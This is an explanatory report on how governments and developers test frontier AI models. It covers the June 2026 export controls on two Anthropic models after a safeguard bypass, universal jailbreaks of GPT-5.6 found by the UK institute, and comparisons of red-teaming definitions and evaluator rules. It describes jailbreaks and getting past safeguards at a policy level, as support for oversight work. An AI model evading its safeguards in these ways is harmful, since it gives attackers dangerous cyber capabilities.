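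Before the change, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 ahead of its release. Their December 2024 report covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. CAISI's first big report after the change, in autumn 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. CAISI measured capability, cost, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and how often the models repeated Chinese state narratives. The last measure is a kind of manipulation test, though it covers only one government's narratives.

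The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a clearer cause of the change of subject than the new name is. It directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for state talking points. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a task NIST (2026) lists in a progress update. That voluntary framework mattered most for the dangers in the bottom two rows of the table.

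In June 2026 the administration reportedly went further and told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story.

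The halt was partial. NIST's news page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August. It also lists a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. All the models named on the page since the June 2025 change are Chinese. The centre still publishes some findings about Chinese models, but the public now learns little from it about American ones.

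If the reports are right, the June 2026 instruction removed the centre's publications but not its tests, since the centre still has agreements with five American developers. Its independence is also in doubt, because officials recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer can still fix a model because of an unpublished test, but outsiders can't learn from it which dangers the centre looked for.

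### Narrow lists and wide ones

The best argument for a short list is that serious tests are expensive. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft warns that cheap benchmarks may suggest a danger that disappears under realistic conditions. It also warns that developers may lack access to experts on chemical or biological weapons, whose knowledge is often closely guarded.

Suppose a company recruits 800 volunteers to measure uplift. Half attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and half without it. If 160 of the first group succeed and 100 of the second, the model almost certainly helps. Now suppose the company spreads the same volunteers over ten dangers, with 40 in each group. At the same success rates, each test would have 16 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be luck, so the company couldn't draw a firm conclusion about any of the ten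 dangers.

Many companies do not test for all the dangers on even the short list. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

A short list can miss dangers because someone has to guess them in advance. The same U.S. AI Safety Institute draft acknowledges that the flexibility of foundation models makes misuse hard to anticipate. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology would pass if the list covered only cyberattacks, as the one in EO 14409 does.

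The cost argument also applies to some dangers more than others. Manipulation is expensive to study because it requires many participants, but a simple test for discrimination is cheap. A developer can send a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The better reason to leave discrimination off a list for frontier models is that the harm depends heavily on how the model is used. A laboratory test of Model B reveals little about how an employer will set it up to sort applications, and anti-discrimination law already applies to the employer. This argument fails when millions of people consult the same chatbot directly, without an intermediary such as an employer.

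The EU Code's two-part list is the most sensible compromise available. Every signatory must examine four dangers in depth and look for others that its model might pose. EO 14110 was similarly open-ended, with the words "such as by", but the only results named in its reporting duty were those on the four interim subjects. A weakness of the Code's open part is that the company that would have to pay for the extra tests also decides whether they are necessary.

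## Dual-use as an export-control category

Export-control laws keep the older sense of "dual-use", which covers items with both civil and military uses. Under these laws, a government can require a licence before anyone transfers an item abroad, and sometimes before anyone shares it with a foreigner at home. The laws do not require AI developers to test their models. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models, and government researchers tested the company's new safeguards before the department withdrew the controls.

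### Four legal definitions

An exporter generally needs a licence if the law covers the item, the transfer counts as an export, and either the item is on a control list or officials object to its likely use.

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement applications. The Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, extend far beyond dual-use items to most commercial goods and technology from the United States. Most of these need no licence for most destinations.

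EU Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Great Britain kept an older EU regulation with almost the same definition, while Northern Ireland follows the current one. China's 2020 Export Control Law and its dual-use regulations, which took effect on 1 December 2024, also cover services and include items that help increase military potential.

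| Jurisdiction | Are model weights controlled? | Is remote access to a model controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No standing control; Commerce can impose one on a single company by letter | No general rule; Commerce claimed the power in June 2026, then withdrew the controls |
| European Union | Not named in the control list as updated in November 2025 | No express rule |
| United Kingdom | Not named in the lists, including the national controls added in 2024 | No express rule |
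| China | Not named in the dual-use list of December 2024 | No express rule, but the definition includes services |

An unlisted item can still need a licence. EU and British authorities can require one if they suspect a buyer will use the item for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. China can impose temporary controls on unlisted items. It also has a separate catalogue of restricted technologies, which since 2020 has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation.

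In the EU and Britain, making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone abroad counts as an export. That clearly covers a download of controlled weights, but much less clearly a chatbot's answer, because the user never receives the model. China could cover this case more easily by treating a hosted model as a service.

American, EU and British rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain. Model C's developer could therefore avoid most of these controls by publishing the weights, even though this would make the model available to any foreign army.

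### The weight control of January 2025

The United States briefly had an export control written for AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added to the control list the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published them. Many transfers of Model B's weights abroad would have needed a licence, while Models A and C were below the threshold.

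Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *Addressing Remote Access* confirms that the rule was never enforced.

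The rule would have covered Model B but would not have required anyone to test it, so withdrawing the rule removed no testing duty. But the withdrawal left Commerce without a published definition of a controlled AI model, so when officials wanted to restrict one in 2026, they wrote to the company directly.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

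According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, a person close to the company also claimed that the government had approved the release.

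Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

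Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

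Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

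Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It gave this reason the same day, and its other models stayed available. The shutdown is one of the clearest cases of wording changing what a developer did. A letter limited to users in the countries covered by the regulation might have changed little, because Anthropic already did not offer its models in China or Russia.

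### The repairs and the new tests

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested whether weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report. It found that several could identify the same software flaws. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this test of marginal risk, the weakness in Fable 5 added almost nothing, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

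The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. If Anthropic's account is accurate, these government testers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", including the old safeguards that had prompted the ban.

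Mythos 5 came back first. It had fewer safeguards and was more dangerous, but Commerce could accept that because it knew who would be using the model. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and, according to Mayer Brown, Anthropic's own foreign staff.

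On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion risk is the chance that an item will reach someone who should not have it. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### How a licence rule led to testing

The letter was issued because of who might obtain the models, and it set no test for Anthropic to pass. But a company that needs a licence has to convince officials that the risk is acceptable. When officials are worried about a weak safeguard, the natural evidence is a repair and a test of that repair, preferably by people they trust. Each day without the licence costs the company money, so it has a strong reason to offer more than the law requires.

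The licence requirement very probably caused the second round of government testing. Anthropic would have had reason to fix a reported jailbreak anyway, but it might not have acted as quickly. An account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, supports this view. He said officials first asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's contrary view that the weakness was minor.

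This way of producing tests gives the next developer little guidance. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed by four members of the House, asked which evaluations and red-team reports the decision was based on, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. Lutnick's published statements about the withdrawal do not give a score or a required level of resistance to jailbreaks.

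The dispute also led Anthropic to promise the government early access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could evaluate the models' capabilities and attack the safeguards before a broad release. The promise applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it excludes a model that only matches the best existing one, and Anthropic would presumably make the comparison itself.

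### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received only a request to give GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners first, not a letter of this kind. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, and that it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company shared the partners' names with the government, and calls the arrangement a short-term step. Testing continued during the preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said CAISI ran more tests before the public launch on 9 July, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

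The table lists the main known tests of both models' safeguards and of the capabilities behind the Fable 5 dispute. Most of the GPT-5.6 entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | What was under test | Tester | Timing | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Safeguards | US government, UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic | Before 9 June | Anthropic |
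| Fable 5 | Whether weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic | 12 to 30 June | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | Old and new safeguards | CAISI | By 30 June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Resistance to universal jailbreaks, using automated attacks | OpenAI | Before the preview, and continuing | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Resistance to universal jailbreaks | Four private organisations | From 3 June, for over a month | OpenAI |
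| GPT-5.6 | Safeguards, in several rounds | UK AI Security Institute | Before 9 July | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Not public | CAISI | Before 9 July | An unnamed source, through Axios |

The private testers started work on GPT-5.6 nine days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, so the letter cannot have prompted their tests. The government's request to OpenAI probably led to at least some of CAISI's extra work. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI changed the models before the public launch (*OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026).

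In every round of its tests, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind, for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the Institute expected to find more. The testers had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers would lack, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Even so, GPT-5.6 went on general release after these findings, which is hard to reconcile with Fable 5 having left the market over a narrow jailbreak.

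Officials also described their role differently in the two cases. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A week later, when Axios reported that OpenAI had permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited Executive Order 14409, which makes government review voluntary.

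### Whether an answer is an export

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Model B to explain a fault in her code, and a computer in Virginia sends back a few paragraphs of text. If remote access counts as an export, Model B's developer has exported something to Canada. If the engineer asked the same question in Boston while working there on a temporary visa, the developer would have made a "deemed export" to Canada, the American term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

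Rozenshtein separates three things that the Commerce Department might claim to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees with access to them but not ordinary users.

The government has a stronger case for treating outputs as controlled technology. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help make. Most answers, such as the one about the engineer's code, would have nothing to do with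 weapons.

Commerce therefore needed access itself to count as an export, which conflicts with its own past positions. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Under a 2016 BIS rule, merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. This is weaker evidence, since Congress sometimes passes a law simply to remove doubt.

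The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to acquire much of a model's ability from its answers, without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make the release of a chatbot a deemed export when it does not do so for other software.

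The comparison fits foreigners inside the United States well, but it fits users abroad less well, because sending a controlled program overseas can be an export even without its source code. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that the developer sends no copy of the model.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). A court could have settled the matter, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate need for a ruling.

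BIS has since found a less contentious way to deal with remote access, at least for chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licence covers the shipment, so BIS does not have to argue that a customer's connection to the data centre is an export.

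### The security case

The government's security argument does not depend on these definitions. Officials feared that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, and Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A foreign service that can get a working attack from an American model gains the same military advantage whether or not it has a copy of the weights. Export law developed around things that people could carry or send, but a hosted model lets people use a capability without receiving the weights.

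Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the fear of diversion a factual basis. Urgency also supports the government's case, because if a jailbreak had really exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5 to anyone with an account, months of public consultation would have been far too slow.

The case is weaker for this particular jailbreak. Anthropic's tests indicate that a foreign spy could have obtained the same help from several models that stayed on sale, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders were losing a useful tool. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

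Commerce could clarify its position without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it, then publish them in an existing temporary category of the control list. Model B's developer could then compare its test results with the published limits before launch. BIS would still have to say whether the control covered a copy of the weights or every answer the model gave to a foreigner.

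## What counts as red-teaming, and who must do it

A developer could satisfy some definitions of red-teaming by running automated prompts for an afternoon, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for weeks of work by qualified teams, some from outside the company. The texts differ on whether the tester must act as an adversary, whether the target is the model or the whole product, whether harmful outputs count or only security flaws, whether testers must be independent, and whether anyone must record the results.

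### What the texts ask for

The White House text of EO 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system. Dedicated teams using "adversarial methods" would do this "most often", so a test without such methods could still qualify. The flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, making the definition much broader than the older one in computer security. An "AI system" was any software, hardware or tool that used AI even in part, so the target could be a whole product.

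*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 Carnegie Mellon University survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. The researchers object that the definition leaves out who should take part, what resources participants need and what should happen to their findings.

Two voluntary texts define red-teaming about as broadly. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile (AI 600-1) describes it in much the same words as the order. The profile allows for teams of experts, ordinary users or both, and for people working with AI tools, but it classes randomised experiments with users separately, as field testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined red-teaming in 2023 as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

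The EU AI Act uses the phrase "adversarial testing" instead. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, mentions "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", as quoted in CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*. The Act therefore treats red-teaming as one example of adversarial testing, whereas EO 14110 treated adversarial methods as one way to do red-teaming. The words "and/or" allow a provider to use only its own staff. Recital 114, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), likewise accepts "internal or independent external testing".

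The Code of Practice barely relies on the term "red-teaming". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists it as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of human uplift. The chapter does require evaluations to include some open-ended testing and to check the safeguards "under adversarial pressure". The more the developer's case for safety depends on the safeguards, the more thorough this check must be. A developer that relies on its model's refusals therefore needs to test its safeguards with many more attacks than one that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous.

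The chapter also uses "red-teaming" in its security appendix to mean checking whether intruders could get into a signatory's networks or buildings. A signatory could do this well without learning anything about its model's responses to users.

The Seoul commitments include internal and external red-teaming of frontier models and systems for severe and novel threats, but do not define red-teaming. California's SB 53 does not require red-teaming. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer may report that none did.

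Britain has no legal definition of red-teaming. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its work as evaluations that measure potentially risky capabilities. In practice, the Institute also attacks safeguards, as it did with GPT-5.6.

| Text | Must the tester act as an adversary? | Model or whole product? | Harmful outputs or security flaws? | Must testers be independent? | Must anyone record the results? |
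|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 (revoked) | No, only "most often" | Either | Both | No | Covered developers had to report any results |
| NIST profile | Usually | Either | Both | No | Recommended |
| Frontier Model Forum | Must probe for harm | Either | Both | No | No |
| AI Act | Yes | Model | Whatever creates systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Code of Practice | For tests of safeguards | Model, with the tools it will have in use | Both, under separate headings | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes |
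| Seoul commitments | Implied | Either | Severe and novel threats | Some must be external | No fixed record |
| SB 53 | No | Model | Whatever creates catastrophic risk | No | Yes, in a published summary |
| UK institute's practice | For tests of safeguards | Model, with or without its safeguards | Both | The Institute is a government body | It reports to the developer and publishes some results |

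Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testing only the model is too narrow. In their account, military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a whole plan, whereas AI companies mostly search a finished model for flaws. They want testers involved from the moment someone proposes a system, when they can still ask whether the job needs AI at all. Red-teaming of this kind would be more useful to a hospital buying a diagnostic chatbot than to a regulator, who needs a test with a definite beginning and end.

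### Five exercises measured against the definitions

Suppose Model B's developer is considering five exercises. The costs below are based on $10 per million tokens, $150 an hour for experts and $25 an hour for volunteers. They exclude design, which can cost far more than running the exercise.

| Exercise | What happens | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The model answers the same 1,000 questions on virology and hacking every time, at 2,000 tokens each | $20 |
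| Automated attacks | Another model writes 10,000 jailbreak prompts and grades the answers, at 4,000 tokens each | $400 |
| Expert probing | Six specialists spend two weeks, or 480 hours in total, trying to get dangerous help | $72,000 |
| Novice trial | 200 beginners spend eight hours each on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, half of them with the model's help | $40,000 |
| Bug bounty | The developer offers outsiders $5,000 for each serious jailbreak | $50,000 for ten, or nothing if nobody finds one |

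The next table shows whether each exercise would count as red-teaming under each text or, for the AI Act, as adversarial testing. It includes OpenAI's own usage, from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a regulator might disagree with some.

| Text | Fixed benchmark | Automated attacks | Expert probing | Novice trial | Bug bounty | Cheapest exercise that would do |
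|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Probably | The benchmark |
| NIST profile | Probably not | Yes, with people involved | Yes | No, it is field testing | Probably | Automated attacks with a person checking them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Probably | The benchmark |
| AI Act | No, though it counts as model evaluation | Yes | Yes | Only if the novices must get past safeguards | Yes, if it targets the model | The benchmark plus automated attacks, both documented |
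| Code of Practice | Yes, as an evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly as monitoring after release | None of them alone |
| Seoul commitments | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Covered by a separate promise | Automated attacks, run once by staff and once by an outsider |
| Ahmad and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Automated attacks |
| SB 53 | No red-teaming required | No red-teaming required | No red-teaming required | No red-teaming required | No red-teaming required | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |

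The benchmark arguably counts as red-teaming under EO 14110 because it is structured and a dangerous answer is a flaw. But a fixed list of questions can only reveal problems its writers already had in mind, which is a reason not to count it. The order never settled the question, and settling it would have made little difference, because developers only had to report red-teaming they had chosen to do.

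Novice trials fit the term "red-teaming" least well, because the participants aren't attacking anything. But they may be the most informative of the five for biological weapons, since they measure how much further a beginner gets with the model's help. A rule that required only red-teaming could therefore omit the test a biosecurity specialist would most want.

The $400 attack run might not satisfy the AI Act, because Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art and tests aimed at systemic risks. The AI Office could reasonably object to 10,000 copies of last year's jailbreaks, or to prompts that only try to make the model swear.

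The Code also limits low-effort testing by requiring testers to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the criminals in the developer's own scenarios would. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes one technique for doing this, "pass@5", in which the model gets five attempts and passes if any succeed. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts passes 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, of such tests. A developer that reported only single attempts could make the same model look less than a third as capable.

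### How companies have done it

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. Five were company tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the sixth was the 2023 contest at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking.

Red-teaming efforts varied widely in length and in the number of people involved. Two of the companies described red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Crowdworkers short of time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so the harder ones might go untested. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4, several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early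 Anthropic model, and over 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, some of which more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model, but a search of public reports would probably miss any cancelled release, because companies rarely publish reports on models they have abandoned. A company can also have good reason to release a model after fixing a problem. More seriously, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had fixed what its testers found. Only three of the six exercises made examples of harmful behaviour public, and one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

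The 104 research papers vary in a similar way. People did the testing by hand in 20 of them, and AI models did part of the work in another 42, typically by generating test cases and finding errors in the answers. The others used search programs that alter a prompt until it works, or attacks on a particular weak point such as the training data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as offensive language, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. A definition that accepts any harmful output therefore lets researchers, and presumably companies, spend most of their effort on contested harms.

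Public reports reveal little about what happens inside a company. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or similar work, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. Staff at outsourcing firms described red-teaming as simulated hacking, while those inside technology companies described something closer to evaluation. Most interviewees became involved only after developers had finished the product, when acting on a serious finding would be expensive. One recalled that a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win.

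Another interviewee's team tested weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the equipment around the model, so EO 14110's definition would have covered it, but the AI Act's "adversarial testing of the model" might not have. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, and they are not evidence about American or European laboratories. But the incentive to apply it exists wherever testers work for the company whose launch they might delay.

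Western companies have used outsiders to red-team their models for some years. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, date the start of the company's external red-teaming to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They distinguish four levels of access: an unreleased model with no safeguards, one with some safeguards, one with nearly all of them, and the released product. Testing a model without safeguards shows what harmful behavior the developer has to contain, but the model may be awkward to use and does not behave like the product. Testing the released product shows exactly the behavior users encounter, but only after they have access to it.

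OpenAI's examples make a good case for open-ended testing. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Probably no one would have written a benchmark for that before hearing it happen. OpenAI then built automated tests for the problem, which it can easily repeat on later models. Ahmad and colleagues also note that external red-teaming is expensive, that its results go out of date when the model changes, and that it exposes testers to disturbing material.

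### Time, testers and safeguards in four recent cases

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing at eight developers, using their system cards and survey answers. The table shows four of them. "Helpful-only" means a version of the model the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Safeguards removed for at least one tester? | Could testers publish? |
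|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | Not given | Yes, after company review |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine named organisations | Over two weeks, up to three | Yes, filters off and a helpful-only version | Yes, after company review; freely for tests of the released model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Several, not named | Over three weeks, up to five | Filters off, but no helpful-only version | Not given; Google's own staff wrote the reports |
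| Grok 4 (xAI) | Some, not named | Over five weeks | Yes, a helpful-only or base version | Yes, after company review |

xAI looks the most generous in this table, but its entry comes entirely from its own survey answers, and nobody can check the work of testers it does not name. The periods are also the longest that any tester received, and they measure access instead of hours worked. Nine organisations with two weeks each may well do more than one with five. For Meta's Llama 4, the Institute found no mention of outside testing at all.

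Even with its filters off, Gemini 2.5 Pro could refuse a dangerous request because of its training, and a tester might mistake that refusal for a lack of knowledge. Testing a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse such requests, makes this mistake much less likely.

Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design the tests and analyse the results. Testers of GPT-5 had at most three weeks, or 15 business days, but the Code had come out less than a month before the model, and testers who reuse an existing method need less time. In 2026, four private organisations had more than a month to test GPT-5.6 before its public launch. The Code's wording may have contributed to the longer period, but the evidence for this is weak. Those organisations were looking only for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI had enough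 reason to look for them without the Code, because models had become much better at hacking over the previous year.

### Independent evaluators under the EU Code

The Code goes further than the AI Act on who must test. For each systemic risk, both a signatory's own staff and independent outsiders must evaluate its model. The signatory does not need outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

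That second exception could become a loophole. Few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, and the Code sets no minimum fee. A developer could offer poor terms, receive no suitable applications and test with only its own staff. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, whose main evidence would be the developer's account of its search.

The Code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free to reach its own conclusions. Read strictly, the financial condition might exclude anyone the developer pays. That can hardly be the intention, since specialists cannot spend a month on Model B unpaid, and Google pays its outside testers. A more sensible reading would exclude a firm that gets most of its income from one developer. The independence of Microsoft's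 red team, one of the nine testers of GPT-5, would also be doubtful because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

Evaluators also need expertise in the danger being tested, experience of testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The signatory must give them the same kinds of access and resources as its own teams, including a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. The signatory may not store or analyse their prompts and results without permission. This protects the evaluators' methods, since a developer that kept the prompts could train its next model to do well on them.

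Outside testing continues after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. EO 14110's definition of red-teaming included no comparable requirements, and neither does the Seoul promise of external red-teaming.

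The AI Office is still working out who qualifies. In June 2026 it invited specialists to a workshop. Under the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), relevant experience included red-teaming, uplift studies and "white-box" work, which examines a model's inner workings. Nineteen organisations attended the workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Participants wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence, which the glossary leaves vague. The Office calls its views provisional, so a developer hiring evaluators this winter has to apply the Code's general wording and record its reasons.

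A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded evaluation", which the European Commission's *Call for participants* defines as giving outsiders access much like an employee's to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could examine models that the company uses only internally, and might notice a worrying training method months before anyone scheduled a test. The danger is that they start to think like the company's own staff. The AI Office is asking whether evaluators should rotate or wait before moving between jobs, and on what grounds a company could censor their reports.

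It is hard to say how much outside testing the Code has added. OpenAI was using external red-teamers three years before it signed, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends third-party assessment only "where appropriate", as a supplement to a company's own teams. The Code is most likely to affect a signatory that would otherwise have used only its own staff, because it makes outside evaluation the default and requires the company to justify an exception. A provider that has not signed can argue that Article 55 lets it choose whether to use outside testers.

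### Access for the British and American institutes

Neither the British nor the American institute can force a developer to hand over a model. The NSA's access under EO 14409 is also voluntary, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

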